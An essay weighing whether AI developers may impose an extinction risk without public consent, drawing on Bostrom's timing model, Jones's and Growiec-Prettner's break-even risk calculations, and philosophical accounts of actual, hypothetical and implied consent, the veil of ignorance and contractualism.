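A ban on advanced AI would also affect people who have not agreed to it, including some dying people who are waiting for useful AI capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that might last for decades, and acknowledges that the world would forgo such capabilities as a result.

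Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the best-known version of this argument. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing. He responds to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it by saying that one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because it assumes that people are safe as long as nobody pulls the trigger. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a slower death without it.

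This argument is about the baseline. Compared with a world in which nobody dies unless AI kills them, a 2% risk looks like pure loss. In the actual world, the 2% project's 160 million expected deaths equal about two and a half years of ordinary deaths. About 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year halt. A halt that removed the AI risk entirely would still lead to more deaths than it prevented if AI would otherwise have prevented more than about a quarter of those ordinary deaths from the first day.

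But the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. At a 10% risk, the expected deaths from AI rise to 800 million, and the halt would save more lives even if AI could have prevented every other death for ten years. A superintelligence would also need time to develop treatments and get them to patients. Counting deaths also treats a ninety-year-old and a newborn alike, although the newborn has far more to lose. Bostrom counts years of life instead, so his result depends heavily on how long people might live if AI development goes well.

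The cost of refusing also depends on the alternative. Bostrom starts by comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, which makes that cost look as large as possible, though he goes on to consider delays. If the world waited ten years and then built the technology more safely, it would lose the people whom AI would have saved during those ten years, but not everyone who would die if superintelligence were never built. Narrower medical AI might also find cures that save some of the people who would otherwise die during the delay.

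The daily deaths create another problem for a unanimity rule, however many there are. Suppose Ana is eighty and wants AI developed quickly, while Ben is twenty and wants to wait. Ben can block development if it requires everyone's consent, but Ana can block a halt if halting requires everyone's consent. Developers must either continue or stop, so one of the two must live with a decision they rejected. A defender of unanimity who gives the veto to Ben and not Ana needs a reason to treat stopping as the default.

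### Is failing to rescue different from endangering?

The usual reason is that endangering people is worse than failing to rescue them. A company that builds a dangerous AI would be responsible for the deaths it caused, whereas a company that stops work would fail to prevent deaths from diseases it did not cause. Suppose a chemist could cure every patient in a hospital by releasing a gas over the town, but the gas has a 2% chance of killing everyone who lives there. She would need the town's permission, and if the townspeople refused, the patients could not complain that the townspeople had endangered them.

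The same distinction exposes a weakness in Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A heart surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would give him decades more life, or on a healthy passer-by because somebody else's life depends on it. If AI is like surgery, it resembles the practice in which consent matters most. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

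Bostrom's defenders could answer that a ban would stop others from attempting a rescue. A bystander who holds a lifeguard back from a drowning man does something worse than a lifeguard who decides not to swim out to him. In the same way, a government that banned superintelligence would be holding back companies that want to help.

Yet it is sometimes right to hold a rescuer back. A police officer may stop a man from driving his injured wife to hospital across a crowded playground, even though she may die as a result. If the road is empty and the risk to others is slight, the officer should let him through. The amount of danger to others matters, and so does whether the rescuer could take a safer route. Nozick takes a similar view of factories. He asks whether neighbours who stop a factory owner from using an efficient but very risky process must compensate him, and answers, "Surely not."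 The AI companies would have no better claim to compensation than the factory owner. Ana's claim is stronger, because she loses a chance of treatment and did not create the danger.

Governments also have less room than private citizens to say that they merely failed to rescue someone. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states have a duty to regulate AI. But it also notes that the UN agency UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to protect that right, for instance against outbreaks of disease. A health minister who blocked a safe cure could not excuse herself by saying that the disease caused the deaths. So a state that imposed a halt would owe patients an explanation, and probably a serious effort to find treatments in other ways.

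Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) give a more theoretical answer in *The paralysis argument*. Many everyday acts have large and unforeseeable effects on the distant future. A trip to the shops slightly delays other people, which changes whom they meet and when they have children, and over centuries it will probably help to cause some deaths and prevent others. If causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, the deaths prevented do not make up for the deaths caused, and the safest course would be to do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill consider that conclusion absurd and a serious problem for the distinction between harming and allowing harm.

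A critic of AI development can avoid this conclusion by applying the distinction only to foreseeable dangers. Nobody going to the shops can tell what the distant effects of the trip will be, whereas AI developers can describe the disaster they might cause, and some have published estimates of its probability. It would also be odd to cite Mogensen and MacAskill to defend a gamble with extinction, since the response they favour is a very demanding duty to benefit others, focused on the long term.

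The distinction therefore gives Ben a stronger claim than Ana, but his claim has limits. If the risk from AI were one in a billion and the technology would certainly cure Ana, his refusal would be hard to defend.

### What survives of the consent requirement

Ben's veto also fails in a case where everyone's life is at stake. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. A space agency can push it aside, but the attempt has a 2% chance of causing the same disaster. The agency should launch even if one person refuses. The version of the principle closest to singling out AI would still forbid the launch, so requiring unanimity is wrong even for risks of extinction.

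Discarding the requirement altogether would be hasty. The philosopher David McCarthy, whose view Smith discusses, thinks that every imposed risk infringes a right but that strong enough reasons can outweigh the right. For example, a man who suddenly falls ill and will die without a drug may take it from a stranger's stockpile if he has no time to ask. The drug still belongs to the stranger, and taking it for fun would have been wrong.

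Smith objects that this view makes rights too weak. If a neighbour's right not to be exposed to the risk of a toast fire gives way to somebody's wish for toast, the right gives little protection. A defender can avoid the objection by saying that trivial risks infringe no right, while keeping the presumption that serious risks require consent. Some risks in between will be hard to classify, but a 2% chance of killing everyone is clearly serious.

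The presumption also limits which benefits can justify the risk. Smith assumes that nobody may infringe another person's rights merely for pleasure, however great the pleasure. If so, a company can't justify a risk of extinction by promising more comfort to people who already live well. Higher incomes are a better reason where poverty is killing people. Preventing deaths or some other catastrophe is a better reason still, if the company has evidence for its claims and could not get most of the benefit more safely.

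A weaker alternative would require companies only to justify themselves, by publishing their reasons and answering objections. They certainly owe people that much, but a company could publish an excellent report, convince nobody, and continue. Under a presumption of consent, the company must stop if its reasons are not good enough. Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers, saying they should show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small.

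Somebody then has to judge whether the reasons are good enough. Altman and Amodei are poorly placed to do so because their companies stand to gain. Nozick raised the same problem in 1974, when he wrote that permitting risky acts whose benefits are "great enough" helps little unless society has a way to decide which acts those are.

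## How much extinction risk would a self-interested person accept?

One way to judge the company's 2% project is to ask whether the gamble would be good for one person, counting only her own income and years of life. Economists answer this by calculating her **break-even risk**, the probability of death at which she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If it is above 2%, the project is in her interest, though that alone would not entitle the company to go ahead. Estimates of break-even risk for AI range from about one in 100,000 to 97%, and a few assumptions account for most of the gap.

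### Calculating a break-even risk

Economists measure how good a year of life is for someone with a number called utility, and they usually set the utility of being dead at zero. This is a choice of scale, like setting zero degrees at the freezing point of water, but it means that a life worth living has a utility above zero.

Call the woman's utility today u(now) and her utility if the project succeeds u(after). If the project kills her with probability p, accepting it gives her an average of (1 − p) × u(after), because death contributes nothing. Refusing gives her u(now). She is indifferent when the two are equal, which happens when

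p = 1 − u(now) / u(after).

Her remaining years cancel out, provided that success makes her richer without making her live longer.

The formula depends on how much the person values being alive compared with being richer. Jones measures this with v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, divided by the size of the change. For example, a worker who wants an extra $1,000 to take a one-in-10,000 risk of dying implies a value of $10 million. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

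The remaining ingredient is relative risk aversion, or gamma, which describes how fast extra consumption loses value as a person grows richer. If c is her consumption as a multiple of what she has today, the standard utility function is

u(c) = k + log c when gamma is 1, and

u(c) = k + c<sup>1 − gamma</sup> / (1 − gamma) otherwise.

The constant k is set so that her utility today equals v. With v = 6, k is 6, 7 or 6.5 when gamma is 1, 2 or 3. When gamma is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds 0.69 to her utility. When gamma is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite consumption could add only 1. When gamma is 3, the first doubling adds 0.375 and infinite consumption could add only 0.5.

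The 2% project doubles her income. With log utility her break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.69, or about 10.4%. It is 7.7% if gamma is 2 and 5.9% if gamma is 3. She should accept in all three cases.

A person who cares more about staying alive would refuse. With log utility, the break-even risk is about 1.4% if v is 50, and the person would refuse the 2% project once v exceeds about 34. For someone with average American consumption, a v of 34 corresponds to a value of a statistical life of about $54 million, more than five times Jones's figure. So people who would turn down the project on selfish grounds either value their lives far more than Jones assumes or don't believe the promised benefits.

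### Faster growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

In Jones's simplest model, people choose how long to keep using AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as the 10% gain exceeds 1% of v, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption, so people should stop once v reaches 10. In the model, v starts at 6 and rises as people grow richer, because extra money does less for them while another year of life is worth more.

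With log utility, v rises very slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. If gamma is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If gamma is 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, when they have run a 2% risk.

A person who accepts a 33% risk of death does so for a surprisingly small gain in expected utility. With log utility, becoming 55 times richer raises her utility from 6 to 10. Multiplying 10 by her two-thirds chance of survival gives an expected utility of about 6.7, an improvement of about 12%. The result also depends heavily on the yearly risk, which Jones made up. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, they should never start, and the acceptable risk falls from 33% to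 zero.

Jones's second model is closer to the 2% project, because everyone faces a single risk at the start. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year, compared with 2% without AI. Jones also gives later years less weight, discounting them at 1% a year. The highest acceptable risk is then 35% when gamma is almost 1, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3.

A person with a gamma of 3 would accept a 5.9% risk to double her income but only a 1.9% risk for 10% growth that never ends, because the two calculations use different baselines. In the first, her income stays at its present level if she refuses. In Jones's second model she gets steadily richer even if she refuses, and the extra growth takes time to arrive.

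Even immediate infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1% for a gamma of 2 and 2.6% for a gamma of 3. With log utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing and says much of the economics literature concentrates on gamma values above 1.

In his slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarizes his earlier findings as an accepted risk of 33% with log utility and "2% or less" with a gamma of 2 or 3. The second figure fits a gamma of 3, but for a gamma of 2 his earlier paper gives 4% in one model and 4.9% in the other, so a person with that gamma would accept a 2% risk.

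### Longer lives

Money has limited value to someone who already lives well, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. Jones supposes that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9% to 29% for a gamma of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a gamma of 3.

Nearly all of this comes from the longer life, and faster growth adds only a few percentage points. A person with a 1% chance of dying each year who discounts the future at 1% a year values her remaining life at 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 undiscounted years. If her chance of dying falls to 0.5% a year, that value rises to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 66.7. She would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%, for the longer life alone.

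Bostrom leaves income out and counts years. If a person faces a constant yearly chance m of dying, she can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m<sub>0</sub> be that chance without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> the chance after a successful launch, and let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of a year of life in each case. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it improves her prospects when

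(1 − x) × q<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub> > q<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>).

This is the earlier break-even formula with quality-weighted years in place of utility. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a friendly superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly risk of death is about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If quality of life stays the same, the acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling quality of life as well would raise it to 67%.

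The 97% figure depends on treating 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. A person who reasoned this way would give up 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400. Bostrom doesn't expect real people to do that. He observes that few would stake their lives on a coin flip that could double their remaining years.

He therefore tries a utility function in which later years add less than earlier ones, with a risk aversion of 0.26 taken from research in health economics. This figure can't be compared directly with Jones's 2 or 3, because it describes how quickly extra years of life lose value, while Jones's figures describe how quickly extra consumption does. Using it in the simple choice between launching now and never launching lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%.

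Discounting makes a much bigger difference to that choice, because it reduces the value of the distant years a person would be gambling to gain. At 3% a year, Bostrom's middle discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. Adding the risk aversion of 0.26 lowers it to 35%.

Discounting has a less predictable effect in Jones's work. In the version with infinite consumption, he lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%. For a gamma of 3 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9%, because the future people might lose counts for more. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because the added years also count for more. But the rate can be negative only because Jones subtracts the birth rate to count people not yet born, so the calculation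 describes a planner acting for society rather than a self-interested person.

Jones's low cutoffs and Bostrom's 97% therefore differ mostly because they assume different things about how much AI will advance medicine. Someone who expects AI to bring rapid growth but few cures should use the low cutoffs if her gamma is 2 or more. Someone who expects AI to end ageing can rationally accept a very high risk, but her reasons for expecting that cure need to be as good as her reasons for believing in the danger.

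### Waiting for a safer launch

A person who can wait while researchers make the technology safer should be much more careful than the 97% suggests. Bostrom works out that she should launch at once only if the risk is below

B × (C − A) / (C × (B + r)).

Here A is the value of her remaining life without superintelligence, and C is its value after a successful launch. B is her yearly death rate plus her discount rate, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose she doesn't discount the future and the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, so r is about 0.105. If she has 40 years left and 1,400 to gain, the threshold is about 19%.

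At a 19% extinction risk, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. A self-interested person would have roughly the same chance of dying of something else during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Above 19%, waiting removes more danger than it adds. If the risk today were 50%, she would still prefer an immediate launch to no launch ever, but she would do better to wait a little over nine years.

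Slower safety work doesn't always justify a longer delay. With an initial risk of 50%, a person should wait about four years if the risk halves every year. If it falls by only 1% of its current level each year, she should launch immediately, because she would probably die of old age before waiting did her much good. In Bostrom's tables, long delays make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is steady but rather slow.

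The project with a 2% risk would still go ahead at once under the assumptions that gave the 19% threshold. But if safety work were fast enough, for example halving the risk every few months, even a short delay would be worthwhile.

Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest after engineers have built a superintelligent system and just before they deploy it, because researchers could then study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for some months or a few years. This plan depends on keeping the system contained during the pause, which the Hugging Face break-in makes doubtful. If containment fails, hurrying through the earlier stage is much less appealing.

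Jones did not include the option of waiting in his models, although he acknowledged that it might be best to delay AI until the risk could fall no further. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden 2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, added the option to pause. Houlden later found an error in the code and reported in August 2025 that pausing is the best choice in some cases in the corrected model.

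### An estimate of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far lower figure than Jones with a model that looks nearly the same. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable job and takes over the important decisions. If its goals match human welfare, consumption grows by up to 40% a year, compared with 1.75% without such an AI. If they don't, everyone dies at once.

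Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for a representative person should accept an extinction risk of no more than about one in 100,000 in their preferred case, which assumes a risk aversion of 2, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. With log utility and the same growth and discounting, the planner should accept a 45% risk. With log utility, the planner should accept even certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover. With a risk aversion of 2, the delay would have to be at least 379 years.

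Risk aversion can't explain the gap between one in 100,000 and Jones's 4.9%, since gamma is 2 in both. The explanation is how good the two papers assume life already is. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(c) = (c<sup>1 − gamma</sup> − 1) / (1 − gamma),

where c is consumption as a multiple of the least a person needs to survive. When gamma is 2, this becomes 1 − 1/c, so utility can never exceed 1. Their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, as if they had measured consumption in dollars and assumed that a person could survive on one dollar a year. Someone at that level has a utility of 0.99998. Infinite wealth could add almost nothing, so she should risk almost nothing to get it.

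This amounts to a v of about 47,000, compared with 6 in Jones. A person who spends $47,000 a year would value one year of her life at more than $2 billion, and nobody behaves as if that were true. Keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but setting v at 6 raises the acceptable risk from about one in 100,000 to about 7.8%. Their claim that a realistically cautious society would almost never build such an AI therefore depends heavily on the scale they chose for consumption. With log utility, the scale matters much less because v is then about 11.

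They do have a separate reason for caution. In their model, misaligned goals may not cause extinction immediately, and the danger can also build up as the economy grows. Jones and Bostrom leave out both possibilities by assuming a single risk at the start.

### One person standing in for eight billion

All these calculations are for a representative person, so they don't show how much people would disagree. The table uses Jones's utility function to calculate the highest risk of death that each of three people should accept in exchange for a doubled income, if v is 6 for a person who spends $40,000 a year.

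| Yearly consumption | Log utility | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 11.6% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| $40,000 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| $200,000 | 8.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

If gamma is 2, the person on $200,000 should refuse the 2% project while the other two accept it. A higher gamma also makes the richest person less willing to accept risk and the poorest person more willing, because it makes money more valuable to people who have little of it.

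The function gives implausible results for people who are poorer still. With a gamma of 2, utility falls below zero at about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone who lives on less would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less, and hardly any of them would agree. Jones calibrated the model to an average American, and it doesn't extend to the world's poor. Anyone who claims that the poorest people would welcome the gamble needs better evidence, such as surveys of those people.

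The function also suggests that AI company executives should be unusually cautious because they are rich, but they have not behaved that way. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people so successful in business are probably less risk-averse than average, and that competition may also make them feel forced to gamble. Jones, too, wonders whether entrepreneurs are simply not very risk-averse. With log utility, even someone who spends $40 million a year should accept a 5% risk of death to double that spending. If executives are that tolerant of risk, a risk that seems reasonable to them could be far too high for most of the people who would share it.

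The risk a self-interested person would accept also depends on age. Bostrom says that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. Ana, at eighty, has perhaps ten years left, while Ben, at twenty, has perhaps sixty. Suppose safety work reduces the risk by 10% of its current level each year. By Bostrom's formula, Ana should then want to launch at once if the risk is below 48%, but Ben only if it is below 13%. At a risk of 30%, Ana should want to launch today and Ben should want to wait about eight years, by which time Ana would probably be dead. The formula understates their disagreement because it spreads Ben's risk of death evenly over his life, when a healthy 20-year-old is almost certain to survive an eight-year wait.

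The average of their two thresholds would be about 30%, which suits neither of them. Ana's and Ben's wishes might differ less than their interests do, since, as Bostrom points out, an old person may love a grandchild and a young person may love a grandparent. Their wishes could also differ more if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or whether it will cure anything.

A selfish calculation also gives the same result for a risk of extinction as for a disaster that kills the same share of people on average. Bostrom notes in a footnote that his risk figure could represent the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people at random would pass his simplest test, as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years. A selfish person who didn't know which group she would be in would gain life expectancy from the launch, though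 most people would still call it a massacre. Jones notes the same feature in his own model, and thinks people who regard extinction as worse than an equal individual risk might want lower cutoffs.

Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". In the models, somebody can choose the launch date, but no government or company has that much control, and a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects. The 97% figure is only the level of risk at which an immediate launch stops raising average life expectancy, compared with never launching. A developer who quotes it as the risk people would accept is ignoring discounting, the option to wait, and everyone who is more like Ben than Ana.

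## Does hypothetical agreement justify real risk?

A break-even risk shows at most that a gamble would be good for someone. A developer who has asked nobody might also claim that people would accept the gamble if properly asked. That claim can mean several very different things, as a hospital case from Canada shows.

### Three answers for one unconscious patient

In 1979 Georgette Malette arrived at an Ontario hospital unconscious and bleeding badly after a car crash. A nurse found a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood transfusion under any circumstances. The doctor believed she would die without a transfusion and gave her one. She recovered and sued him for battery, and in 1990 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld her $20,000 award.

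Malette's card shows that she would have refused the blood. A rational person who cared only about her own years of life would have accepted it, since it offered her decades at little risk. We could also ask what rule people would choose for hospitals behind a **veil of ignorance**, without knowing which member of society they would be. They might well tell doctors to respect such cards, because any of them could turn out to be a Jehovah's Witness. But someone who thought mainly about the lives at stake might choose differently.

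All three choices are imaginary, but only the first has much to do with respecting Malette's own will. Doctors rely on this first kind of choice in emergencies. They treat an unconscious stranger when nobody can ask her, delay would be dangerous and nothing suggests that she would refuse, and they do only what is necessary until she wakes up. AI developers can't use this justification, because a company or government could ask the public through a survey or a vote, and some people have already said no. Launching a superintelligent system also isn't a temporary measure until people can decide for themselves.

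Guessing what somebody else would choose is also hard, even for people who know them. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. Their surrogate decision-makers underestimated how reluctant they were to trade away time. When researchers asked again a year later, the surviving patients would give up even less. If surrogates misjudge one patient they know, a company has little hope of guessing what billions of strangers would choose.

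### Eight billion patients and one operation

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, a heart patient can expect to live several more months without a bypass. Whether he should have the operation depends on his tolerance for risk, how much he cares about distant years, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. Bostrom thinks each of these factors has a clear parallel in the decision about when to launch superintelligence.

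A hospital patient weighs the risks and benefits of surgery for himself. Two patients with the same diagnosis and odds can decide differently, and the surgeon accepts both decisions. In Bostrom's models, the modeller chooses numbers to represent these judgments and applies them to everyone.

The case is much harder when the operation is shared. Suppose a new machine can operate on all ten heart patients in a ward at once or on none of them, and using it would add years to their average life expectancy. Nine patients agree, but the tenth has a mild form of the disease and refuses. The surgeon must either operate on him against his will, which the gain in average life expectancy would not excuse, or deny the other nine an operation they want.

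Häggström would settle for majority consent, and wants AI companies to get it through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In *Full speed ahead!* he takes Bostrom's silence about consent as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Häggström also objects that the models mostly count a person's own well-being over time and leave out her other preferences. He cares about future generations, for example, but the analysis covers only people alive today. He invites readers to ask an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects the person to ridicule the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone who favours an early launch could reply that such people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism,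 but he rejects a kind that offers people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

His prediction is a guess, and a person who laughs at the question may be rejecting its premise. She might take the trade if she believed that somebody could keep her healthy for a thousand years. But then her hypothetical agreement depends on a belief she doesn't hold, perhaps for good reasons.

Bostrom anticipates part of the objection in a footnote, where he lists reasons why people's stated preferences about timing might not match their interests:

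- They may have different beliefs about how risky AI is or how good life after it would be.
- They may care about other people, such as a grandchild, or about generations not yet born.
- They may want glory, profit or influence from building the technology.
- They may misunderstand their own interests, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

Some of these are reasons to discount what a person says. If she has misread the odds, a better explanation might change her mind, and an anonymous survey might get a franker answer than a public one. But concern for a grandchild or for future generations is part of what she wants, not a mistake, so any claim about what she would agree to has to include it. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out between young and old, but concern for people not yet born can't cancel out this way, because they have no preferences to offset it.

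The best reply on Bostrom's behalf is that he is giving a prognosis. A cardiologist who tells a patient that surgery would probably lengthen his life gives him information he needs to decide, without insulting him or operating on him. Similarly, people can't give informed consent to superintelligence, or sensibly refuse it, unless somebody works out what they stand to gain and lose.

I think that reply would be enough if the paper only judged whether taking the risk would be good for people. Häggström suspects that its disclaimers will let Bostrom disown the advice when critics attack it, while others go on using it. His worry has some basis, because the conclusion still presents the fast approach and late pause as a practical implication. A cardiologist who thinks an operation would be good for a patient still needs the patient's consent before operating.

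### Did people agree by living under the rules?

A bolder argument is that people have, in a sense, already agreed. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, Posner (1980) used consent to argue that judges should favour rules that make society as wealthy as possible. He reasoned that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided that nobody cheated or forced him. People don't expressly consent to most legal rules, so Posner relied on implied consent, asking what they would have agreed to if reaching an agreement cost nothing.

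Posner's main example is car accidents. Under strict liability a driver pays for any accident he causes, and under a negligence rule he pays only if he was careless. Suppose the negligence rule is cheaper to run, so that every driver spends less on insurance overall. A woman hit by a careful driver gets nothing from him, but she has paid lower premiums for years, and Posner treats those savings as compensation paid in advance. All the drivers would have chosen the cheaper rule, so he infers that they consented to it.

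A company could defend the 2% project in the same way, by arguing that everyone who dies in the bad outcome was compensated in advance with a 98% chance of a doubled income. The company could then describe the failure to pay the victims as a bargain they had accepted.

Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, replied that Posner had confused consent with self-interest. A rule may have been good for a person's prospects even though she never agreed to it. Dworkin had made a similar point in the 1970s, when he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, a buyer can't force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

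Posner's defenders can point out that judges often fill gaps in contracts by asking what the parties would have agreed to. But those parties chose to make a contract, and the judge is working out its details. The public has no contract with OpenAI about extinction that a judge could complete.

Malette's imagined refusal mattered even though blood was good for her, so it seems too sweeping to say, as Dworkin's view implies, that "they would have agreed" adds nothing to "it would have been good for them". The philosopher David Enoch explains when hypothetical consent matters by separating two meanings of autonomy. One is having the last word over one's own life, which only actual consent can protect. The other is living in line with one's deepest commitments, and there it can matter what a person would have said. On his account, hypothetical consent counts only when it is based on a particular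 person's commitments, so a company can't appeal to it after merely calculating what would benefit an average American.

### Inferring consent from other choices

Officials can infer consent from what people do, which is less direct than a signed agreement but less hypothetical than a thought experiment. *Risk and Consent* (Douglas MacLean, 1982) discusses this kind of consent in risk decisions that a central authority makes for many people. For example, an official might look at how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs and conclude that the public accepts similar risks at a similar price. In MacLean's view, broadly, the more indirect the consent, the more a justification has to depend on something else, such as whether the decision is rational or fair.

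The wage example suggests that, for the inference to be reasonable, the workers should know the danger and have decent alternatives. A man who takes a deadly job to feed his children has shown little about what risks he finds acceptable. The new risk should also resemble the old one in size and kind, and the people concerned should be able to object if the official is wrong about what they accept.

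Economists' figures for AI risk rely on inferring what people would accept from the risks they take for pay. Jones values a statistical life at $10 million, which prices a 2% risk of death at $200,000 per person. But a roofer who accepts a one-in-10,000 risk for extra pay has not shown that he would accept one 200 times as large, and he has certainly not put a price on a risk to his children. He can also leave roofing, which he could not do with an extinction risk. This indirect consent gives some support to a regulator's choice of guard rail height but very little to the 2% project, so nearly all of the project's justification would have to come from the claim that the gamble is rational or fair.

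### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

A veil of ignorance is meant to make hypothetical agreement fair. A rich person can't favour the rich if she doesn't know she is rich. But philosophers and economists disagree about how someone behind the veil would choose, and the result in the 2% case depends on the answer.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that the chooser should assume she has an equal chance of being anyone. If she is rational, she will then choose the option with the highest average utility. In a world of three people who spend $20,000, $40,000 and $200,000 a year, doubling everyone's income raises average utility from about 5.93 to 6.47, using Jones's utility function with a gamma of 2. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to about 8%, so she would approve the project with a 2% risk.

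The person on $200,000 would refuse the risk if she knew who she was, since her own cutoff is 1.4%. She agrees behind Harsanyi's veil only because it hides the fact that gives her a reason to object. Hiding a fact is the purpose of a veil when that fact is an unfair advantage, but it is more troubling when the decision is whether to risk a particular woman's life.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls assumed that his choosers don't know how likely they are to be any particular person. He argued that they should follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of the 2% project is immediate death for everyone. The worst outcome of refusing is the life of whoever is worst off today. If that life is worth living, maximin rules out the project, and would do so even if the risk were one in a billion.

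Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd. In a 1975 article he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the better job she must fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should stay in New York however small the chance of a crash.

Rawls proposed maximin for choosing the principles of a society's basic institutions, not as a rule for everyday life or single projects. He thought it made sense when three conditions held together: the choosers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above what they can already secure, and the other options could turn out unbearably badly. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend precaution about climate change. They fit real AI development better than the 2% project, where everybody knows the odds. But a person living on $1,000 a year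 may care a great deal about doubling her income, in which case the condition about gains fails for her.

Maximin also works only when the status quo has a tolerable worst case. When the asteroid has a 50% chance of killing everyone, the worst outcome is the same whether or not the space agency acts, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. A sensible person would pick the smaller risk. Bostrom's heart patient example is meant to show that humanity is in a similar position, since everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence.

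Whether he succeeds depends on how much the timing of death matters. Dying today and dying in the status quo are fairly close together for Ana, who is eighty, but sixty years apart for Ben, who is twenty. Thousands of young children also die every day in the status quo. A person behind the veil could turn out to be one of them, so her worst possible position is just as bad without the project. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst positions. This favors refusing the project, because extinction would put everyone in the worst position, while the status quo puts only some people there.

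### What could a person reasonably reject?

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. His contractualism uses no veil of ignorance, so people know who they are, and each objects on her own behalf. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's, without adding up many small complaints to outweigh a large one. Complaints can also concern more than welfare. Scanlon thinks people have reason to want a say in what happens to them, so someone could object that nobody asked her about a gamble, even if it was good for her.

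A contractualist assessing risk must decide whether to measure each person's complaint before the outcome is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of death. Judged ex post, the second vaccine seems forbidden, because about a thousand children will die and each has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Judged ex ante, every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, and a loving parent would choose it, rightly in Frick's view.

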